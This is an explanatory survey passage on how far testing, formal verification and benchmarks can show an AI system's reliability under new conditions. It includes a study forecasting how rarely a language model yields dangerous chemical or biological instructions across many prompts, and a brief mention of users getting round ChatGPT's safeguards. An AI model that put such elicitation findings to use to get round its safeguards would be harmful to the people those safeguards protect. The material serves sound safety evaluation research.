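Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose an observer starts out treating every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible and then sees the system run for a time $t$ without failing. The probability that it will run for another $t$ without failing is

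$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justifies even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Showing that a billion such hours are likely requires evidence beyond the test.

### Getting more from fewer trials

A simulator can provide extra evidence by making rare events common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and the car hits one such pedestrian in a thousand. On the road, that collision would happen once in a billion miles. A simulator can stage the scene in every run, so 10,000 runs would produce about ten collisions. Multiplying the simulated collision rate by one in a million gives the rate per mile.

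For this to work, the engineers have to know that the scene exists and how often it happens, and the simulated car and pedestrian have to behave as real ones would. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road miles with simulation and accelerated testing, but expect uncertainty to remain.

Engineers can also count evidence from before the test. If the previous version of a car drove 200 million miles without a death, a developer might add those miles to 75 million death-free miles by the new version and claim 275 million. This assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, including in situations that neither has encountered.

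Knowing how a system is built can also substitute for trials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that detects objects with two different sensors, such as a camera and radar. If each sensor misses one object in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same object once in 100 million. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from heavy snow that blinds both at once, both will miss the same object at least once in 100,000, a thousand times the calculated rate. Novel conditions are a likely source of such shared failures because neither sensor's designers planned for them.

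In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to learn more from each prompt used to test a language model. A model's reply varies between attempts, so a prompt that gets a refusal in one attempt may get dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of getting such a reply the prompt's elicitation probability. It shows how close a refused prompt came to working, which a pass-or-fail test does not record.

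They then extrapolate from the worst prompts. Let $p$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that $-\ln p$ often shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ bring it to 4.1, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should succeed about once in 60 attempts. The actual method fits the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

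Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the model's highest probability of giving one specific harmful answer across 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they could lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it appears.

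The longest extrapolation in the study was by a factor of 1,000, while going from 10,000 test prompts to one day of 100 million uses requires a factor of 10,000. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and note that attackers adapt to a model and users take it into new settings. Their forecasts account for deployed models receiving many more prompts than were tested, but they did not study what happens when the kinds of prompts change. They suggest continuing the measurements after release, when developers can see what people actually ask.

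### How a proof about a network works

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without sampling any of them. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tiny network computes

$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = a - b.$$

It answers "cat" if the score $s$ is above 0.1 and "dog" otherwise. Here $a = 1$, $b = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$, so the answer is "cat". The input set is every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon$, and the property is that the answer is still "cat".

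Bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. Then $a$ is at least 0.8 and $b$ is at most 0.4, so $s$ is at least 0.4 and the property holds.

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the same calculation gives $a \ge 0.4$ and $b \le 0.8$, so it shows only that $s$ is at least $-0.4$, which is inconclusive. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest $a$ with the largest $b$, and no single image has both. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such overapproximations can lead to "stupid mistakes", though it says the general approach works well in practice.

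A solver can still prove the property by splitting the proof into cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $b = x_1 - x_2$ and the score simplifies to $2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $b = 0$ and the score is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.4. Both lower bounds are above 0.1, so the property holds. However, a network with $k$ undecided units like $b$ can have up to $2^k$ cases. The best tools compute bounds for each case and split only the cases that those bounds don't settle, a strategy called branch and bound.

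With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the property is false. If the second pixel goes fully dark, then $a$ and $b$ are both 0.6 and the score is 0. The verifier returns that image as a counterexample.

The successful proof covers every image within 0.3 of the original and no others. It also shows only that the answer stays the same across those images, not that it is right. The image with brightness values 0.9 and 0.1 is in the proven set, so if it shows a dog, the proof guarantees a wrong answer.

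Developers summarise many such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under small changes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to make such proofs succeed, on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.0% when every pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Another network, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Like ordinary accuracy, these percentages are averages over test images, so they are estimates for the test distribution.

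A road-sign classifier from the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on illustrates this limit. Its developers trained it on German signs, and it classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, but only 82% of Chinese signs of the types that also exist in Germany. All the properties to be proved about it in the competition concern small changes to German images.

### What the tools can handle

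In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 24 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track the year before.

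The people who submit problems choose ones that tools can solve or almost solve, so a success rate of 94% does not mean that tools can verify 94% of networks. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it came with only 18 problems, some of which allowed a single pixel to change. The image classifiers based on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. One robotics task allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

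A few problems come closer to novel conditions. In one set, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verification tool must prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. Such a proof covers a realistic shift, but only to the extent that the generating network represents it accurately, and someone had to anticipate that shift.

The verifiers also make mistakes. The winner returned one incorrect or unsupported verdict in the main track, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so it can give a borderline input a different answer from the one in the proof. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

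Large language models are well beyond this scale. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of 20 pieces. A verifier that uses the model's internals can do better, but the amount of computation grows quickly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a method that takes about 54 seconds per input on a transformer with 265,000 parameters, and extends part of the analysis to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

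*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) reports that researchers offer other kinds of guarantee for the largest models. Some researchers certify a filter placed around the model against a limited class of attacks, some give statistical guarantees for a particular distribution of prompts, and some enforce explicit rules on the model's actions while it runs. None of these guarantees bounds the worst behaviour of the network itself.

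### Judging a new domain by agreement

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, used a verifier to choose among networks before deployment in unfamiliar conditions. They hypothesized that good decision rules are similar to each other, while bad ones are bad in different ways. If so, networks that agree with each other on unfamiliar inputs are probably right.

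Researchers trained several networks on the same task, changing only the random seed, and kept those that did well under training conditions. They then specified a wider range of inputs. To find the largest possible disagreement between each pair of networks across that whole range, a verifier repeatedly checked whether any input could make their outputs differ by more than a given amount. The researchers removed the quarter of the networks that disagreed most with the others, and repeated the process until the remaining networks had similar disagreement scores.

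In one experiment, 16 networks learned to balance a pole on a cart moving along a short track. On a longer, shifted track, 11 did poorly. The method kept only three networks, all among the five that did well. In another experiment, 16 networks controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Nine failed when the link was much more congested than in training, and the method removed all nine. It also removed every failing network in two other tests. In one, networks had to drive a car out of a valley. In the other, networks trained to add numbers between −10 and 10 had to add numbers up to 1,000.

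The comparison covers every input in the chosen range, so the developers do not need to know how often each input will occur, but they still have to specify the range in advance. Agreement does not guarantee correctness, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, such as treating every link as a sign of spam. In all four experiments, at least some of the networks handled the new conditions, so there was a good group to find.

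### The guaranteed safe AI debate

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to cover a network's effects on the world as well as the network itself. They argue that testing is inadequate for powerful AI systems because it always depends on the test inputs being similar enough to the real ones. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations, so they say developers should assume distribution shift will occur.

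The proposal called guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world, including what its builders are uncertain about. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The weakest guarantee the proposal allows is an estimate of that limit that converges on the right value as computation increases.

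They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Such a proof holds only relative to the world model. If the model describes roads or tyres wrongly in some novel condition, a proof that a car always stops in time is still valid, but the real car may not stop in time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone could build an accurate world model for the hardest cases. For example, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a piece of DNA harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

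Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be imprecise as long as every statement in it is true. For example, it could include an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the exact value. Formal methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation. A road model could assume only that tyre grip never falls below some low value, and a proof based on it would hold on both dry and wet roads. Ammann adds that a monitor should compare observations with the world model while the system runs, and hand control to a trusted backup if they conflict.

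This answers the objection that no model is exact, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that the stated limit on grip is low enough. If black ice is more slippery than the model allows, the guarantee no longer applies. Lowering the limit extends the guarantee to more slippery roads but makes the car less useful. With a limit of zero, the car can't be proven safe at any speed above a standstill.

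In the discussion below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that overapproximations could be both sound and informative, and said that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains. Hatfield-Dodds also thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring can still be useful alongside a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model and a monitor checks whether that condition still holds. However, it can detect only violations that show up in the observations.

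Steve Omohundro, another co-author, agreed in the same discussion that current proof methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers. Omohundro would leave the network unverified and place between it and the world a simple gatekeeper that lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. On DNA, Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. Nobody, Omohundro said, had proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. The proof would cover novel requests, because the machine would reject any sequence not on the list. It would also reject a new vaccine until the board approved it, and the safety of the listed sequences would still depend on the board's judgement.

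## Benchmark experiments on unchanged models

The most direct way to find out how new conditions affect a model is to test it in them. Researchers score a trained model, without changing its weights, on labelled data from a different source. The gap between that score and its score on held-out data from the original source estimates how much performance the model loses under that particular shift.

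### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and by 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on the same test images from it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and then ran existing models on the new images.

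Every model lost accuracy. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. On CIFAR-10, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points.

Chance cannot explain this drop, because with 10,000 new images the sampling error is about one point at most. The results also count against a more popular suspicion, that developers had gradually tuned their models to the particular images in the old test. The newest models would have had the most tuning, so they should have lost the most. Instead, models with higher scores on the old test tended to lose less on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed.

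Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their old levels. A difference in image selection too subtle for the written procedure to prevent had lowered the best model's score by more than ten points.

### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications. Six of them give an idea of the results for ordinary models of the time:

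| Task | What is new | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Name animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find wheat heads in field photos | Region | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from satellites | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Flag toxic comments | Focus on one group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Complete Python code | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

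The scores are percentages, but the measures differ between rows. Both land-use figures are for the region where the model does worst. For comments, the first figure is the average over all comments and the second is for the model's worst demographic group.

A model may score lower in a new place because the data there are harder for any model. The wheat model was trained mainly on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in North America, its heads are harder to pick out. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the new fields, and scored both models on the same test images. The second model scored 63.3%, 13.7 points higher than the first, so the gap comes from the first model's lack of training data from the new fields. They made the same comparison for land use. For the tumour, animal and code tasks, they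 instead compared scores on familiar and new data.

This kind of control can also show that a shift is not the cause of a difference in accuracy. One task was to predict from New York police records whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training on the worst-served groups alone did not reduce the differences. The likely cause was noisier data, perhaps from biased policing.

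Shifts can also combine. In the satellite images, the model did about equally well in every region until the images came from later years, when it did worse in some regions than in others. A tester who tried a change of region and a change of year separately would have missed this.

### Training methods designed for new domains

Most methods for preventing such losses use training data from several domains, such as several hospitals, and look for patterns that hold in all of them. One penalises features whose average values differ between domains. Another, invariant risk minimisation, penalises features for which the best decision rule differs between domains. A third gives extra weight to whichever domain the model handles worst. Koh and colleagues tried all three on WILDS and found that the methods generally did no better than ordinary training, which minimises average error. The exception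 was detecting toxic comments, where giving extra weight to the neglected groups raised the worst group's accuracy from 56% to 70%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a larger comparison, called DomainBed, of eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Each test used a domain held out from training. For example, a model might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. The study trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but mostly against weaker baselines. With a bigger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, ordinary training beat the published results of the specialised methods.

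One of the seven datasets shows why a better method may not help. It consists of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label, but the relationship between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% when the experimenters chose its settings using data from the training domains, and 70.2% when they used data from the test domain. So the method could produce a much better model, but the training data gave the experimenters no reason to choose it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method, including ordinary training, relies on an assumption about what stays constant, and that nobody can test this assumption beforehand.

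Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) takes its tumour, satellite and comment data from WILDS, and *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites the success of well-tuned ordinary training in DomainBed. But the scores above come from models built in 2020 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how much performance a current model would lose on new domains. Researchers now also have to check whether models trained on much of the internet have already seen data from the "new" domains.

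### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. These models may behave differently in new conditions, and their held-out scores give no basis for choosing between them.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Two cases fit this rate equally well, one with $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$ and the other with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. Separate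 evidence about how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two cases, whereas more data from the early weeks would not.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a model fits the training data best by learning the wrong rule. In one set of skin lesion photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around some of the lesions because they already suspected cancer. A model had to use the ink to get the best possible held-out score, so every well-trained model would share the defect. Under underspecification, a model with the right rule scores just as well as the others, so luck determines whether the developer gets it.

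D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same kind of model repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then gave the models stress tests, each of which measures how a model handles a particular kind of change. Fifty ImageNet classifiers averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the ordinary score did not predict which would do best.

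Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease also had similar scores on held-out images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. For two of the models, confidence matched accuracy about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but not on the new one.

Another experiment used 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, with scores between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of precision. When the experimenters shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the held-out data, so relying on the hospital's timetable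 had not improved the scores.

The same thing happened with language. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions differed in how closely their judgements about sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" followed the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and had little relation to a version's accuracy on the task.

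The share of the loss in new conditions that comes from underspecification varies widely. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the fifty ImageNet classifiers averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so a better random seed would have recovered almost none of the loss. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that repeated training runs varied by an average of 2.6 points in new conditions and 2.0 in familiar ones, excluding two datasets where performance is measured on small groups. They suggest that training on many domains, and choosing the final model on yet another domain, may have reduced the variation.

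Developers can therefore reduce underspecification by adding information, including stress tests for the changes they expect. But D'Amour and colleagues also found that among models with equal held-out scores, success on one stress test often poorly predicted success on another. So passing tests for known changes is weak evidence that a model will handle an unknown change.

### Accuracy on the line

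*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results. It evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in familiar ones, on axes stretched to spread out scores near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the points lay close to a straight line. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, which equals 1 when every point is exactly on the line, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for the satellite images. Old and new kinds of model mostly shared the same line, and more training data or longer training moved a model along it.

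The bounds from learning theory limit how far the two accuracies can differ, but do not predict this pattern. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. Imagine each class as a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift brings the two clouds closer together by a factor $\alpha$, widens them by a factor $\gamma$, and pushes their centres in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one a classifier uses, so the push has little effect. What remains is

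$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, does the stretching. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier that scores 90% in familiar conditions would score about 82% in new ones, and one that scores 99% would score about 95%.

The line fails on some shifts. Models that found tumours with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, as the cloud model would suggest. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the slope can even turn negative. A model may fit wrong training labels by putting small weights on many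 irrelevant features. This can do little harm in familiar conditions, but the errors add up when those features change.

The straight lines are consistent with the results on underspecification. A line drawn through models with accuracies from 40% to 80% shows that big improvements usually carry over to new test data. D'Amour's fifty classifiers differed by about a tenth of a percentage point on the original test, so a line would predict almost no difference between them on new data, and nearly all the variation there was scatter around the line.

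A developer also has to test several models in the new conditions before fitting the line, because its slope and height differ from shift to shift. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, but only 1.1 on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes the need for labels from the new conditions by measuring how often two models give the same answer, which requires only inputs. On shifts where accuracy follows a line, agreement between models tends to follow a line with almost the same slope, so a developer can use agreement to estimate accuracy under the new conditions.

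Garg and colleagues, who proved that no estimator can work for every shift, also proposed one called average thresholded confidence, which needs only a single model. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs right. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of the photographs fall below, say 0.7. If 250 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs from the new conditions fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method works as long as the share of answers below the threshold still matches the share of wrong answers, even if the confidence values are not accurate as probabilities.

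It often does. Across image and language benchmarks, including the rebuilt ImageNet test and WILDS, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But like any method that uses only inputs, this one cannot detect concept shift. A model that relies on a misleading clue can also stay confident after the clue stops working.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of this kind, reports that an estimate based on agreement between models ranked the models almost correctly by accuracy on two shifts, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926. The models' confidence values were badly wrong on both shifts. A correct ranking helps a developer choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

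### Does very broad training leave anything novel?

Broad training helps a model handle new conditions. A model trained on a large share of the internet has already seen sketches, snow and foreign road signs, though it can still fail on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. It scored 52% on ObjectNet, twice the score of the ordinary ImageNet classifiers, although its size may account for part of the gain.

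Much of the debate concerns CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web and did unusually well on tests of distribution shift. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether this was because the training data already contained images like those in the tests. It removed the training images that most resembled the test images and retrained the model. Accuracy barely fell, and the model still did far better in new conditions than ImageNet models with the same score on the ordinary test.

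*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead removed a whole domain from the training data. It compared CLIP models trained only on natural photographs with models trained on equally many images, of which roughly a tenth were renditions such as drawings and paintings. The models trained only on photographs were much less accurate on renditions at every dataset size. The two results are compatible because CLIP's accuracy did not depend on having close matches to the test images in training, but it did depend on having some renditions. Its success with drawings is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle a kind of image missing from its training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also warns that the presence of test domains in the training data often compromises tests of CLIP and similar models.

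The pattern also appears in forecasting. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested forecasting models on measurements recorded after the models were trained, so they could not have seen the answers. The largest advantage went to one model's family, in the domain that made up most of that model's training data, and the family had no advantage in any other domain. The paper recommends holding out whole domains for testing, which requires developers to disclose what they trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial developers often don't disclose this.

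Rewording a test question is not enough to make it new to a language model. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that ask the same thing as a test question in different words. These duplicates existed for 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and all the problems in another. In controlled experiments, training on duplicates of some benchmark questions raised accuracy by up to 22 points on other questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicates in the training data. Most of the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks of similar skills.

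Models can also fail on kinds of variation they have already seen. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy before and after ten changes to prompts. Typing errors, which are not new to language models, reduced accuracy from 96% to 80% on a task about prices. Rephrasing reduced it from 98% to 71% on a task about who does what in a sentence, while longer prompts reduced accuracy by only one point on another task. Current models may well cope better with typing errors.

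Broad training makes many once-novel conditions familiar, so a developer can reasonably expect fewer surprises from a very broad model than from a narrow one. But it cannot supply facts that arise after training ends, such as a new tax rule. It also makes the remaining gaps harder to find, because nobody outside the developer's company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows exactly what the training data contain.

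### How researchers choose the shifts

Every benchmark here contains shifts that somebody knew about before running the test. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that caused large losses, so they left out several that did not, including some changes of product category in Amazon reviews and of location in images for self-driving cars. They also wanted problems that a model could plausibly solve. They left out a dataset on how proteins bind to DNA partly because no model they trained could handle all the cell types at once, even with data from each. Because of this selection, the average loss in WILDS is not an estimate of what a model will lose in an unfamiliar hospital or forest, which could be higher or lower.

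Stricter selection would not remove this limit, because scoring a model under new conditions requires correct answers that someone has already recorded under those conditions. The rebuilt ImageNet test comes closest to an exception. Its makers tried to avoid a shift and found one only after collecting and labelling the new photographs.

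## Experiments with models that read context at runtime

The models in those benchmarks processed each photograph or comment without using anything else from the same camera or hospital. A model can also take in earlier inputs from the same place along with the current one. Its weights stay fixed, but its output for a photograph can then depend on the photographs that came before.

### The offset example

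Suppose a sensor's reading is

$$x = y + m + \text{noise}$$

where $y$, the correct answer, is $+1$ or $-1$, $m$ is an offset that varies between sites, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At the training site $m$ was 0 and the two answers were equally common, so the best rule was to answer $+1$ whenever the reading was above 0. At a new site $m$ is 3. Readings there cluster around 4 for positive cases and around 2 for negative ones, so almost all of them are above 0. The old rule answers $+1$ nearly every time and is wrong in about 49% of cases.

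A rule that uses context can set its threshold to the average of the earlier readings at the site, without needing the correct answers for them. One earlier reading lowers the error rate to about 29%, and 25 readings lower it to about 17%. With more readings, the average settles at 3 and the error rate falls to about 16%, the same as at the training site.

Now suppose 90% of the cases at the new site are positive. The average reading is then 3.8, close to the middle of the positive cluster, so the averaging rule misses about 42% of the positive cases and is wrong about 38% of the time overall. The fixed threshold is wrong only about 10% of the time, because it almost always answers $+1$, which is usually right. The averaging rule treats the average as the offset, which is correct only when the two answers are equally common.

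A more sophisticated rule could also use the spread of the readings, whose variance is 2 when the answers are balanced and 1.36 when 90% are positive. From the spread and the lopsided shape of the data, the rule could estimate both the offset and the share of positive cases, and its error rate would be about 7%. But this assumes that the noise is the same as at the training site. And if someone had wired the sensor backwards, so that positive cases gave the lower readings, a balanced site would produce exactly the same readings as before, and no rule that uses only the readings could detect the change.

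### Adaptive risk minimization

An engineer wrote the averaging rule above by hand, but in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) train a model to learn how to use the other inputs. They sort the labelled training data into groups, for example by the person whose handwriting it is. Each training step shows the model a whole batch of inputs from one group without their labels, then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors the model makes after seeing the batch. In one version, a small network converts each input into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives the average of these lists along with the input it has to classify. Of the two other versions, one recomputes the model's internal statistics and the other updates its weights, so both are forms of test-time adaptation.

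One person's "a" can look like another person's "2". Given only two characters from a writer as context, the model classified an ambiguous character as "2", but given 50, including other examples of both, it correctly classified it as "a". On writers absent from training, the averaging version scored 85.7%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training. The averaging version scored only 81.5% when its training batches mixed writers, so most of the gain came from training on one writer at a time.

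The method assumes that a group's inputs contain information about how inputs relate to answers in that group. Zhang and colleagues note that if the inputs contain no such information, the model gains nothing from seeing them.

### In-context risk minimization

Averaging can lose details that appear in only one or two earlier inputs. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces in-context risk minimization, which uses a transformer because it can use each earlier input separately. Each training step picks one environment, such as one writer or one hospital, and draws a sequence of examples from it. The model predicts each label from the current input and the inputs before it, without the earlier labels. After training, it does the same with inputs that arrive one at a time from a new environment.

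In theory, an ideal model that reads context at runtime behaves, when given no context, like the best single rule for the pooled training data. As context from a training environment grows without limit, the model approaches the best rule for that environment, if the inputs reveal what is distinctive about it.

New environments require stronger assumptions. Gupta and colleagues assume that the inputs of each of the two classes follow a normal distribution, and describe an environment by each class's share of the inputs, centre and spread. Unlabelled inputs can reveal the two distributions, but not which class each one belongs to. The researchers therefore also assume that the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. They prove that some algorithm can then make the best possible predictions from unlimited context.

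In the offset example, an offset of any size meets this condition as long as positive cases still give higher readings than negative ones. If the sensor were wired backwards, the closest match would be a mirror image, and the algorithm would get about 84% of the cases wrong. The theorem also shows only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that a transformer learns it from finite data.

Gupta and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with the averaging version of adaptive risk minimization. The figures are average accuracy, in percent, in environments absent from training:

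| Task | Ordinary training | Adaptive risk minimization, 100 earlier inputs | In-context risk minimization, no context | In-context risk minimization, 100 earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, new writers | 79.3 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Digits at new angles | 94.2 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 68.6 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Photographs with new corruptions | 31.8 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 |

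In the handwriting experiments, accuracy rises by nine percentage points once the model has seen other characters by the same writer, and 25 characters are enough for most of that gain. For the writer with the lowest accuracy, the model reaches 70.6%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training.

On the tumour images, the model makes the largest gain in the table before it sees any context at runtime, and context then lowers its accuracy slightly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context teaches the model better features. The transformer design alone does not explain the gain, since the same design trained without context scored 50.1%. But this dataset is a weak basis for comparing methods, because Miller and colleagues' equally accurate models differed widely at the new hospital.

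With no earlier inputs to use as context, adaptive risk minimization scored 36.5% on the rotated digits, while in-context risk minimization scored 93.6%, close to the 94.2% of ordinary training. In-context risk minimization probably did well because every training sequence begins with an input that has no context, so training covers that case too. A developer who expects context to be missing at times can train for it in the same way.

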